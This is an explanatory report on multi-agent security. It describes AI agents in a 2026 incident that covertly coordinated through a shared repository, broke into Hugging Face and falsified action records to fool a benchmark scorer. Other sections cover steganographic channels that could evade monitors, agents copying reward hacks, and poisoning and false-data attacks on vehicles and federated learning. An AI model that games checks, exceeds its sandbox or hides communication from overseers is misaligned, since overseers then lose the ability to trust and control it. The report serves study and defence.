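A "violation" here is a timing error, such as booking a flight before the visa check has finished, so none of these percentages is a rate of security failures. The study shows that a model without joint rules would misdescribe many ordinary tasks, but does not measure how often combining agents gives them a dangerous ability.

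### What the model leaves out

The calculation finds only results that follow from its list of rules. If nobody has noticed that two tools can be combined to publish an address, the closure will not include that result and the coalition will pass. This is again Rushby's problem of overlooked interactions. An analyst can still look for known combinations in advance. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes a similar check on permissions spread across a company's agents, to find combinations that need human approval or tighter limits.

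The model also treats capabilities as permanent. In practice, passwords expire, budgets run out and administrators withdraw permissions, so the model can predict dangers that would never arise. Because adding an agent can only enlarge the closure, the model covers only harmful emergence and cannot represent a guard that blocks other agents or an honest majority that protects a group.

Spera acknowledges that the basic effect is old. In logic programming, two sets of facts can together imply something that neither implies alone, and security researchers have for decades studied attackers who combine privileges. Spera presents the application to AI agents as new. Spera works for Minerva CQ, a California company, and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods, so there is a commercial interest in persuading companies that they need such checks.

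### Coordination that a monitor cannot see

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues explain more broadly why secure agents can form an insecure group. Agents hold private information, networks amplify small disturbances, and a group can begin to act as an agent itself. Shared memory and other common resources help agents coordinate, but also give attackers a way in. The paper, first published in 2025 and revised in 2026, proposes "multi-agent security" as a field of research. Its agenda includes designing safer environments and communication protocols, tracking where data came from, monitoring groups, containing damage and working out which agent caused it. Much of this concerns threats that the researchers expect but have not yet widely observed.

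They claim that harmful coordination may be undetectable even to someone who sees every message. Their argument relies on steganography, which means hiding one message inside another. A language model writes by choosing each word at random from the likely ones. An agent could encrypt a secret so that it looks like random numbers, then use those numbers to choose its words. The resulting text would have the same statistics as ordinary text. Another agent with the same model and key could recover the secret from the words.

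Agents can communicate covertly only under several conditions. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, specifies a passive monitor, which reads messages without altering them and has limited computing power. The agents must also have enough choice in what their messages say. A landing controller that may only answer "granted" or "refused" can hide very little in its wording. Finally, the agents need to share something, traditionally a secret key. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that published keys can serve instead, and that a scheme by Vaikuntanathan and Zamir could let agents covertly agree on a key without published keys.

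Agents that exchange free text could plausibly meet these conditions, but the conditions establish only what agents could do in principle. The 2025 paper leaves a formal treatment of undetectable threats to later work. It cites experiments by Motwani and colleagues in which language models with no training in steganography passed hidden messages past equally capable overseers. Evading those overseers is a weaker result than being undetectable to every efficient monitor.

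A monitor that rewrites agents' messages can disrupt hidden communication between them, but it can also make them worse at their task. In one set of trials, teams of agents were given 50 simple computer programs to write, such as games. They fully succeeded on 15 when their messages went through unchanged, and on only three or four when another model paraphrased the messages. The agents kept some capacity to send hidden messages despite the paraphrasing.

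Limiting the size of a hidden channel may not limit the damage. Agents that can reason could use a single leaked bit to reveal whether a named person has a particular illness, whereas an ordinary program would not deliberately leak the most harmful bit. Schroeder de Witt argues that a limit on leakage implies a limit on harm only in three cases: if the sender does not choose strategically, if the agents lack the shared knowledge to agree on which damaging fact to leak, or if the channel is too small to carry even that fact. The argument is theoretical, but it means that the small leaks described by Brackin and colleagues could be serious even if nobody combines them.

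The claim of undetectability covers only messages, not their effects. Agents that secretly agree to steal data from a database still have to access it, and someone may notice when they do.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages.

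OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a test program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that could not be solved as intended. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among 198, out of 898, that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved.

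About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began in earnest on 11 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. METR found that their main aim was to learn how ExploitGym scored their work so that they could fool the scorer. They feared a check that OpenAI's version did not perform, and the attack did not improve their scores.

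Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and this was wrongly assumed to keep the agents apart. OpenAI had cut the direct connections between them, but they still shared an environment because all the sandboxes fetched software packages from one repository. The repository's makers had not designed it to hide users' activity from one another, and an agent with only the access it needed to install packages could leave text there for others to read.

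Clearing the messages did not stop agents from communicating through the repository. They had done so since May, and OpenAI wiped an earlier message board when it rebuilt the repository in early July after an outage. New agents were communicating through the rebuilt repository within a day of starting work.

METR concluded that the group reached several results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A single agent could not have run some of the experiments even in principle. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot learn what happens next, but it can arrange for other agents to find out. Some agents also ran tests that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. Methods spread quickly. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents used techniques shared on the board to falsify records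 of an agent's actions, although METR found only small trials of this.

The evidence that the agents achieved more together than they could have alone has gaps. METR did not run comparable agents in isolation, and one agent found both the stolen credentials and the first serious flaw at Hugging Face, though it was working on a project that others had started. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 per cent of the participants in the attack. OpenAI agreed the scope and could remove confidential details, but METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where its report noted otherwise.

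The incident also exposes a limit of Spera's model. About 95 per cent of the participants were copies of one research model. If an analyst lists only built-in skills and permissions, a thousand identical agents have the same closure as one, so Spera's model predicts no new danger. These agents mostly pooled discoveries, computing time and a willingness to sacrifice individual runs. An analyst could add each discovery to the list of capabilities, but would have to know in advance what the agents would discover.

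The coordination was detectable. The agents wrote their messages as cryptic but readable directory names in the repository. OpenAI says one of its teams saw message-board activity in late May, but the people who led the response to the July outage did not know how significant it was.

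## Security in groups of vehicles and drones

Vehicles and drones affect each other through movement as well as messages. When a car brakes, the car behind has to brake too, even if neither has a radio. This physical coupling can turn one machine's small error into a large one elsewhere in the group. It can also protect the group, because machines that travel together can check each other's positions and limit the influence of a member that sends false data.

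### String stability

A platoon is a line of vehicles that follow one another automatically. Each car measures the gap ahead with radar or a camera, and in many designs it also receives the speed and acceleration of the car in front by radio. *Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) distinguishes two requirements. Internal stability means the platoon returns to its intended gaps and speeds after a disturbance. String stability means a disturbance does not grow as it passes down the line. In a platoon with only internal stability, every car recovers eventually, but the cars at the back may brake far harder than the leader did.

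Suppose each car in a line passes on a disturbance multiplied by a gain *g*, so that after *n* cars the disturbance is *gⁿ* times its original size. With a gain of 0.9, the disturbance shrinks after ten cars to 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 times its original size, so if the leader slows by 5 km/h, the tenth follower slows by less than 2 km/h. With a gain of 1.1, the disturbance grows to 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59 times its original size, and the tenth follower slows by about 13 km/h. Testers using only two cars could easily miss the difference.

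The gain also depends on how fast the disturbance varies, so a controller might damp a sudden jolt but amplify a slow wave of braking. *Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)* (2017) therefore uses the largest gain over all frequencies, written ‖*H*‖∞, and counts a platoon as string stable if that gain is at most 1.

Cars that rely only on their own sensors cannot achieve string stability at a constant following distance. They can either leave a gap that grows with speed or use radio. According to *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation* (2017), radio improves string stability and lets cars follow more closely. The radio link therefore protects the platoon in a way that no car can achieve alone, but it also lets an adversary influence the cars behind.

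### One compromised car

*Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection* (2024) considers a car that receives messages normally but sends false reports of its acceleration. Suppose the third car in a line brakes while reporting that it is speeding up. The fourth car's controller responds to the report by closing the gap until its radar readings outweigh the false message. The cars further back then react to the fourth car's movements. All of them still meet their specifications in McLean's sense, even if they crash, because those specifications assume that reports are true. String stability limits how much the disturbance grows as it passes down the line, but it does not protect the fourth car.

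An adversary can also alter a car's control settings. If one car in a line of ten has a gain of 3 and the other nine have gains of 0.9, the disturbance at the end is 3 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 1.16 times its original size. If the altered car has a gain of 2, the final disturbance is only 0.77 times the original, although the cars just behind the altered one still experience an amplified disturbance. Similarly, *Secure Event-Triggered Control for Vehicle Platooning in the Presence of Modification Attacks* (2023) derives a safe range for one control setting and shows that a platoon becomes unstable if every car is outside the range, but may stay stable if only some are. A controller whose oscillations keep growing is more dangerous, because followers that each remove a tenth of the disturbance cannot contain the growth.

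*Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks* points out that a platoon can be stable in every mode and still become unstable when it switches between them. For example, let *d* be a car's error in distance and *v* its error in speed, in suitable units. In mode 1, each step changes them to 0.5*d* + 2*v* and 0.5*v*. In mode 2, each step changes them to 0.5*d* and 2*d* + 0.5*v*. Either mode alone brings both errors to zero. The table shows the errors when the car alternates between the two modes.

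| Step | Mode | Distance error | Speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 5.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 11.1 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 5.6 | 23.6 |

An adversary who can make an adaptive car switch between modes could therefore destabilise it without altering either mode. The paper proposes a controller that keeps the platoon's errors within a fixed bound, but proves string stability only for the nominal platoon.

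Platoons can also resist some attacks by combining measurements from several vehicles. *Distributed control under compromised measurements* (2020) describes a line of five vehicles in which an attacker falsifies the first vehicle's satellite position. Each follower knows its own position and measures its distance from the vehicle ahead. If the second vehicle is at 480 metres and its radar shows the first vehicle 20 metres ahead, the first must be at 500 metres, whatever its own receiver reports. The first vehicle could not make this correction alone. The check fails if the attacker shifts every vehicle's satellite position by the same amount, because the positions and gaps still agree.

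Designers can also limit how strongly a car responds to radio messages, as *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation* proposes. A tight limit keeps a false report from pushing the platoon into an unsafe state, but it also reduces the benefit of an accurate warning that the car ahead is braking hard.

### False objects in shared perception

Cars can share sensor data as well as speeds, so one car can learn from another about a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry. In the simulations for *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025), cars that shared data did better overall than cars that relied on their own sensors, as long as communications worked normally. Sharing also introduced errors, even without an attacker. Perception was on average 15.4 per cent worse in scenarios with driving violations than in those without.

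An attacker can introduce such errors deliberately. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) tested an attack by one car that belongs to the sharing group and has a valid identity. Authentication does not stop the attack, because the messages do come from that car.

In the attacked systems, each car turns its laser scans into a feature map, a grid of numbers that a neural network can interpret, and sends the map to the others. The receiving car merges the maps and looks for objects. The attacker's software works out what its scanner would have recorded if a nearby vehicle were slightly out of place. It then amplifies this false signal to outweigh the other cars' data, and a small neural network refines the result. The calculation takes about 36 milliseconds, so it finishes before the cars next merge their data.

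Each false position is at most half a metre from the true one, but over three successive frames the victim's tracking software registers the shifts as movement, and its prediction software may predict that the neighbouring vehicle is about to cut in. The attacker can also make a real obstacle appear to be outside the victim's lane, so that the victim brakes too late.

The researchers first tested single frames, with shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres. They counted an attack as successful if the area shared by the detected vehicle's outline and the false outline was more than half of their combined area. The full attack succeeded in 75 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the perception model.

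Making the victim predict danger was harder. In 102 simulated driving scenarios, the target's predicted path came within three metres of the victim in 19 to 50 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the attacker's knowledge. In 45 scenarios recorded on real vehicles, it did so in only 7 to 11 per cent of cases.

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which the victim could react. It braked for no reason in 9 of 12 trials, losing an average of about half its speed within a second. In 4 of 10 trials with a real obstacle, it delayed braking until less than 1.5 seconds before a collision, compared with 2.6 seconds without the attack.

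Existing detectors caught at most about 13 per cent of the scenario attacks when set to give false alarms in 5 per cent of clean cases. Some compare whole feature maps, but the attack alters well under 1 per cent of a map, so the change is too small to stand out from ordinary differences. The paper's proposed detector, PoseGuard, selects objects that could affect the car's driving and checks whether the shared data disagree with the car's own sensors. It then compares the cars' data only around those objects. It caught 58 to 84 per cent of attacks in the simulated scenarios and 49 to 53 per cent in the real recordings.

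PoseGuard mainly detects the amplification, which an attacker can leave out. The table compares the full attack with a version that has neither the amplification nor the neural network's corrections.

| Perception model and data | Full attack: success | Full attack: detected | Simpler attack: success | Simpler attack: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, simulated | 75% | 96% | 42% | 9% |
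| V2VNet, simulated | 94% | 99% | 68% | 15% |
| CoBEVT, simulated | 93% | 98% | 62% | 10% |
| AttFusion, real recordings | 76% | 81% | 58% | 9% |

On the real recordings, avoiding nearly all detection would lower the attacker's success rate by 18 percentage points. These are single-frame results, and the researchers do not report how often the simpler attack leads to dangerous predictions. They also say that PoseGuard does not guarantee protection. False alarms are another problem, because a car that checked one object ten times a second with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. PoseGuard's first two stages are meant to reduce the number of checks, but the single-frame tests skipped them.

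A vehicle may send false information for its own advantage even if no attacker has taken it over. *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design* (Hamad and Steinhorst, 2023) describes "competing collaborative systems", whose members share information but also compete, such as cars that each try to cross a junction first. Secure communication cannot stop a member from sending false information, so the paper recommends that vehicles check whether the information they receive is plausible.

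In Zhang and colleagues' tests, increasing the number of honest cars from one to three made the attack only slightly less accurate, because the attacker's amplified data still outweighed each honest car's contribution. A group needs to combine reports in a way that limits how much any one member can change the result.

### Byzantine agreement

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) studies groups in which some members are traitors that can lie and send different messages to different recipients. When one member sends a value to the rest, all the honest recipients must settle on the same value. If the sender is honest, they must settle on the value it sent.

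Three members cannot be sure of agreeing on an order if one of them may be a traitor. Suppose drone A tells drone B to land, but drone C tells B that A's order was to wait. B cannot tell whether C is lying or A gave them different orders. B must land, since A may be honest. But if A is the traitor and told C to wait, C must wait for the same reason, and the two honest drones act differently.

Four members can tolerate one traitor. The sender gives its value to the other three, each passes on what it received, and each takes the majority of the three values it has. If a recipient lies, the two honest recipients still have two correct copies each. If the sender lies, the recipients are all honest, so they have the same three values and make the same choice.

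A group needs at least 3*m* + 1 members to tolerate *m* traitors, so a group of seven can tolerate two traitors but a group of six cannot. If six were enough, three members could each simulate two of the six and so tolerate one traitor, which is impossible.

In a group of seven, the recipients cannot just pass on what they heard, because a second traitor may lie at that stage. Instead, each of the six recipients uses the one-traitor procedure to pass its value to the other five. Sharing one value takes 6 + 30 + 120 = 156 messages. If each of the seven drones shares a reading, they send 1,092 messages in total.

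The procedure assumes that messages arrive intact, that recipients know who sent them, and that recipients notice when one is missing. Jamming can violate the first assumption, and forged identities violate the second. One hostile drone that poses as three members of a group of seven counts as three traitors, one more than the group can tolerate. The guarantee therefore depends on a way to check identities.

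Unforgeable digital signatures make agreement easier because a sender that signs two conflicting orders exposes itself. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* showed that a group of 2*n* + 1 members using signatures can tolerate *n* faulty ones, so a group of five can tolerate two. Lamport and colleagues later gave a signed procedure that lets honest members agree on one sender's order however many members are faulty. A majority vote on the members' own readings still needs an honest majority.

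If a faulty sensor supplies the original reading, the honest members of a group can all agree on a wrong number. Lamport and colleagues therefore recommend using several separate sensors for important inputs, as well as a procedure for agreeing on what each one reported.

### Resilient consensus

Large swarms often use a less demanding method, in which each member repeatedly averages its value with those of its neighbours. This lets the members agree on, for example, a speed or a meeting point without knowing the layout of the whole network. Plain averaging is easy to attack, because a single member that never changes its own value can draw the whole group to that value.

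*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) analyses a rule that discards extreme values. If a member expects at most *F* compromised neighbours, at each step it discards the *F* largest values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*. It does the same with the smallest values below its own, then averages the remaining values, including its own.

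Suppose a drone holds the value 11, receives 10, 12, 13 and 100 from its neighbours, and allows for one of them being compromised. It discards 10 and 100, averages 11, 12 and 13, and moves to 12. Averaging all five values would move it to 29.2.

The rule keeps every honest member within the range of the honest starting values. If a false value above every honest value survived, the member would already have discarded *F* values at least as large, so at least *F* + 1 of its neighbours would have sent false values. This contradicts the assumption that at most *F* are compromised. The same argument applies to values that are too low.

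Agreement depends on who can hear whom, so members can stay in range and still never agree. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with *F* = 2 and eight honest members in two groups of four. Each member hears everyone in its own group and two members of the other. If one group starts at 10 and the other at 20, every member discards both values from the other group, so no member ever changes its value. This happens even though the network is well connected in the ordinary sense, since an adversary would have to remove five members to split it.

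LeBlanc and colleagues proved that (*F* + 1, *F* + 1)-robustness is exactly what the network needs if at most *F* of its members are compromised and each compromised member sends the same value to everyone who hears it. In such a robust network, for any two groups with no members in common, the members that hear at least *F* + 1 others outside their own group either include everyone in one of the groups or number at least *F* + 1 across both. These members cannot all be compromised, so at least one honest member hears more outside values than it can discard and moves towards the other group.

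A group of five in which every member hears every other meets this condition for *F* = 2, whereas Byzantine agreement without signatures needs seven members to tolerate two compromised ones. The difference comes from assuming that a compromised member broadcasts the same value to all. An attacker who can send different values to different drones, for example over separate links, breaks that assumption.

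*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) describes the condition as much stronger than ordinary connectivity, and says it is needed in exchange for a method that uses so little computation and only local information. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) notes that verifying this kind of robustness is coNP-complete, which means no fast general method is known. Moving drones also gain and lose neighbours, so a network that meets the condition at take-off may not meet it later. The Voronoi paper therefore looks for arrangements of robots that guarantee enough robustness without a separate check.

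Even in a suitable network, the rule only keeps the result within the range of values reported by honest members. A compromised member can still pull the group towards one end of that range, and small false reports, like the half-metre shifts in shared perception, may never look extreme. The rule can also discard a true report, for example when only one drone can see a crane and its report looks like an outlier to its neighbours.

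### Keys from joint motion

Drones that fly together may also be able to create a shared encryption key. Two machines normally agree on a key through a mathematical exchange, which is secure only if the underlying problem is too hard for an attacker's computer to solve. Some researchers instead derive keys from physical measurements that both machines can make but an eavesdropper cannot.

Two machines can derive a shared secret key by measuring the radio channel between them, whose echoes and fading look the same from both ends. TAS-S's *Research Strand 2* lists three conditions for this method: the channel must be the same in both directions, keep changing, and differ from any channel an eavesdropper can measure. These conditions often fail in open air. Fast-moving drones also have little time to measure the channel before it changes. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Secret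 Key Generation for UAV Communications via Codeword Reconstruction*, reduced the resulting mismatches between the two machines' keys, but tested their method only in simulation.

In *Control layer security*, part of the TAS-S project, Wei and Guo (2024) proposed using the drones' movements instead. Each drone steers partly by the other's position and velocity, which anyone nearby can observe. Steering this way also links their roll, pitch and yaw, the angles at which they tilt and turn, which are harder to see. A quadcopter looks much the same from every side, and it can fly forward either by pitching or by turning sideways and rolling, so many combinations of angles are compatible with the same path.

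The drones produce a key in four steps:

1. They use a model of their flight to work out which hidden angles, at which moments, should be closely correlated.
2. Each drone measures its own angles at those moments. It records a 1 if a measurement is above an upper threshold and a 0 if it is below a lower one, and discards anything in between.
3. They exchange error-correction data to remove differences between their two strings of bits.
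4. They process the result to remove what those exchanges revealed.

Wei and Guo tested the first two steps and relied on existing methods for the others. In simulation, the drones produced about 25 matching bits per second when they could observe each other to within centimetres, and about 5 when the observation error was several metres. At those rates, 128 matching bits take between 5 and 26 seconds. The drones cannot identify the matching bits until they correct the bit errors, which uses up part of the key.

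Two home-built quadcopters also flew in an indoor arena at Cranfield University, where a camera system tracked their positions. About 90 per cent of the two drones' bits matched. If errors are independent, correcting a 10 per cent error rate requires revealing at least 0.47 bits per raw bit, so at most about half the raw bits can remain secret.

The two simulated eavesdroppers had hacked the tracking system. One knew only the drones' positions and velocities, while the other also knew their control model and destinations. Both got about half the bits wrong, no better than guessing. The stronger eavesdropper tried to calculate the drones' starting angles from their flight paths, but the calculation greatly magnified small measurement errors.

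That test shows only that one method of eavesdropping failed, and the equations suggest that another could work. In Wei and Guo's model, the drones' states start out uncorrelated, and each drone affects the other only through the position and velocity readings. Once someone has all those readings, drone A's hidden angles give no further information about drone B's. An eavesdropper with the same readings and the control model could therefore pick a random set of angles for B, weighted by how likely each set is given the readings, and compute a key from it. On average, that key would match A's as often as B's real key does. To keep the key secret, the drones would need something the eavesdropper lacks, such as more accurate readings or secret destinations.

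One of the suggested finishing methods, which feeds a short key into a fixed formula to produce a longer one, has a related weakness. The formula adds no uncertainty, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every possible short key. Wei and Guo used physical measurements to protect against attackers with superior computers.

The method does not verify who is flying the other drone. Wei and Guo exclude impersonation from their analysis, so the drones need another way to check identities before they trust a shared key. They also warn that a camera very close to a quadcopter might reveal its yaw and therefore part of the key. They have not yet tested how close the camera must be.

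## How learning and adaptation carry compromise between systems

False data about a car's position can mislead nearby cars while the data keep arriving. If those cars learn from the data, they can continue to behave incorrectly after the attack stops, and other machines may then learn from them.

Adaptation is therefore itself a connection between systems. One system's behaviour can become another's training data, as when firm A's drones learn from delays that firm B's drones caused at the pad. It can enter another system's context, the text that a language model processes when it responds. It can also prompt another system to reconfigure, as when a drone starts ignoring a neighbour whose reports look wrong. A diagram of which systems send messages to each other may leave out all of these connections.

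### Changes in parameters, structure and goals

Changing the numbers inside a learned model or controller, called its parameters, can void any assumption about how a component behaves. For example, if retraining raises the gain of each car in a platoon from 0.9 to 1.1, the platoon will amplify disturbances it used to damp. Learned preferences can also remove the alternative runs that kept a secret hidden, as in the refinement paradox.

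Structure means who belongs to the group and who is connected to whom. Changes to it void assumptions about the number of members. Without signatures, seven drones can tolerate two traitors, but if one honest drone leaves to recharge, the remaining six can tolerate only one. TAS-S's *Final Report* (2024) adds that when members move around, a group that learns together can miss useful training data and produce a worse shared model.

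Goals determine which runs count as acceptable, so a proof about the old goal does not cover a new one. A change of goal can also make an honest member dishonest. In the July 2026 incident, many of the agents stopped trying to solve their tasks and tried to fool the scorer, although no outsider had taken them over. Any analysis that allows for a fixed number of dishonest members assumes that such changes will not push the total above that number.

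### How one member poisons a shared model

In federated learning, several members train one model together without handing over their data. Each round has four steps:

1. A server sends every member the current parameters, θ.
2. Each member trains the model on its own data, obtains new parameters θᵢ, and returns the update Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ.
3. The server combines the updates. In the simplest method, federated averaging with equal weights, the new parameters are θ + (Δ₁ + … + Δₙ)/*n*.
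4. The server sends the result to everyone, and the next round starts from there.

Suppose ten firms train a model with a single parameter. Nine honest firms return an update of +1, and the tenth returns −29. The average is −2, so every firm receives a model moved in the wrong direction, and the honest firms start their next round of training from it. According to *Fake or Compromised?* (2024), a single malicious member can destroy a shared model in this way, yet plain averaging was the only method practical applications used at the time.

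The server could instead take the median, which is +1 in this example. It could also use a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging, much as LeBlanc and colleagues' rule does for drones. Attackers can respond by sending values that are harmful but not extreme. In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025), such an attack raised the error rate of a model trained with a trimmed mean from 21 to 47 per cent on a standard set of clothing images.

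### RAFL

*RAFL* (Yu, Lu and Suri, 2023), TAS-S's own defence, combines several checks. It uses federated meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly to new conditions. Each member adapts the model to its own data in an inner loop, and the server combines the results into a shared starting point in an outer loop.

Before combining the members' updates, the server uses two detectors to look for attackers. One applies fixed rules to a ranking matrix, which typically records how each member's value ranks against the others for each parameter. The detector compares the mean and standard deviation of each member's ranks. For instance, a member that reverses its updates tends to rank near the top for some parameters and near the bottom for others, so its ranks vary unusually widely.

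The other detector is a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. It learns what ordinary updates look like, so a large reconstruction error suggests an attack. The server removes the members it identifies as attackers, then uses similarity to the average model to limit the influence of any it missed.

TAS-S's *Annual Report 2021-2022* shows tests of RAFL over 100 and 200 rounds against four attacks:

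- Sign flipping reverses the direction of an update.
- Gaussian noise replaces or distorts the update with random values.
- "Little is enough" makes changes small enough to stay within the normal spread.
- The zero-gradient attack cancels out the honest updates, so the model stops learning.

The tests compared RAFL with federated averaging, two robust methods (Krum and the geometric median) and no defence. Yu and colleagues report that RAFL was more accurate and efficient than the other defences, but the annual report plots the results as curves without giving numbers, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

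All four are general-purpose attacks that don't adapt to RAFL's detectors. Because one detector keeps learning, an attacker might change its updates slowly enough for the detector to accept them as normal. Similarity weighting could also discount the only drone that has learned to fly in snow. *FL-CLEANER* (2025), a later defence that also uses autoencoders, wrongly flagged fewer than 1 per cent of honest members in tests on two image datasets, even though the members' data differed.

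### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Krauß and Dmitrienko found in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) that researchers had tested most defences against an "adaptive attacker" but disagreed about what the term meant. This makes claims of robustness hard to compare. *GuardFed* (2025) reports that many defences weaken significantly when members have different kinds of data, particularly against stealthy attackers who adapt. One attack it cites bypassed many defences and reduced performance by up to 20 per cent.

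Defenders can adapt too. *FedStrategist* (Haque, Kamal and Hossain, 2025) uses a learning program that measures the incoming updates and chooses how to combine them. The program learned useful strategies even against an attacker designed to defeat some of its measurements.

Another approach is to check the data behind an update. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) considers ten water plants that jointly train an intrusion detector. The detector learns to reconstruct normal sensor readings and raises an alarm when it reconstructs new ones badly. An attacker who controls three plants trains on recordings of an attack as if they were normal, so the shared detector learns to ignore that attack at the honest plants too.

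Updates from honest plants vary because their equipment and daily routines differ, so a poisoned update can go unnoticed among them. Nijsse and colleagues tested seven methods for combining updates. When attackers fabricated sensor readings, four of the methods let through between 73 and 100 per cent of the fabrications.

Their check uses physical laws. Over a short interval Δ*t*, the water level in a tank of area *A* must change by Δ*t* × (inflow − outflow)/*A*. Invented readings can look plausible for each sensor and still break this relation. Each plant supplies a cryptographic proof that its data obey such rules, without revealing the data. The check accepted all 25 honest datasets. Against attackers who knew the rules and altered their data to satisfy them, it prevented 78 per cent of the drop in detection of the targeted attacks (95 per cent confidence interval 57 to 97 per cent).

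The proof covers the data but not the training, so a plant could prove that one dataset is honest and then train on another. In the tests, the check also missed every attack that altered the updates directly, so the server still needs a robust way to combine the updates.

### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

AI agents can adapt without retraining because their behaviour depends on the text in their context. Defences for federated learning do not cover compromise through this text. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that these defences secure joint training among cooperating members, whereas agents may exchange free text while pursuing their own goals.

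*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent therefore had to fail the test or report it, while a cheating agent wrote code that deliberately produced the wrong answer.

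When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent cheated. A further experiment traced the increase to a sentence telling agents that code passing the tests would be accepted. Of the agents that later saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

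Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. Cheating fell from 96 to 68 per cent after a line was added stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw those cheats also cheated. The acceptance label may act as permission, but the code also shows agents a method that works.

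Cheating carried over to new problems, mainly within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent per network cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent. On another, no agent cheated in 3,055 submissions. Overall, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

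That comparison is weaker causal evidence than the experiments with planted records, because Vaid controlled only the planted agents. Neighbours may cheat for a shared reason, such as seeing honest attempts fail. In a separate test, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while almost none cheated when the record was empty.

### From cheating to security failures

The 94 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often agents would copy a break-in, because cheating was the only way to pass the faulty test and harmed nobody outside the experiment. An agent might copy a programming trick but refuse to steal a password. Most of the evidence also comes from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which ran 16,129 of the agents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

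The same mechanism has appeared outside Vaid's experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. One discovered it could redefine a theorem's symbols so that the theorem became trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent techniques while looking for ones to use.

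The July 2026 incident is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have been unusually easy to influence. Vaid avoided this problem by deciding which agents saw a cheat. The experiments therefore give good reason to doubt that an agent that follows rules when tested alone will also follow them in a group, though they do not show how often it would commit a serious breach.

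### A simple model of spread

Suppose each newly compromised agent compromises *R* others on average. If 10 agents are compromised at the start, wave *t* adds 10*Rᵗ* more. The table compares *R* = 1.2 with *R* = 0.8.

| Wave | New cases, *R* = 1.2 | Total so far | New cases, *R* = 0.8 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 25 | 99 | 3 | 37 |
| 10 | 62 | 322 | 1 | 46 |
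| 20 | 383 | 2,250 | 0 | 50 |

A fix that lowers *R* by a third, from 1.2 to 0.8, keeps the total from ever exceeding 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50. A one-third reduction from 2.4 to 1.6 would slow the spread without stopping it. Xu's condition for attacks on a network, λ₁ < β/γ, is a threshold of the same kind.

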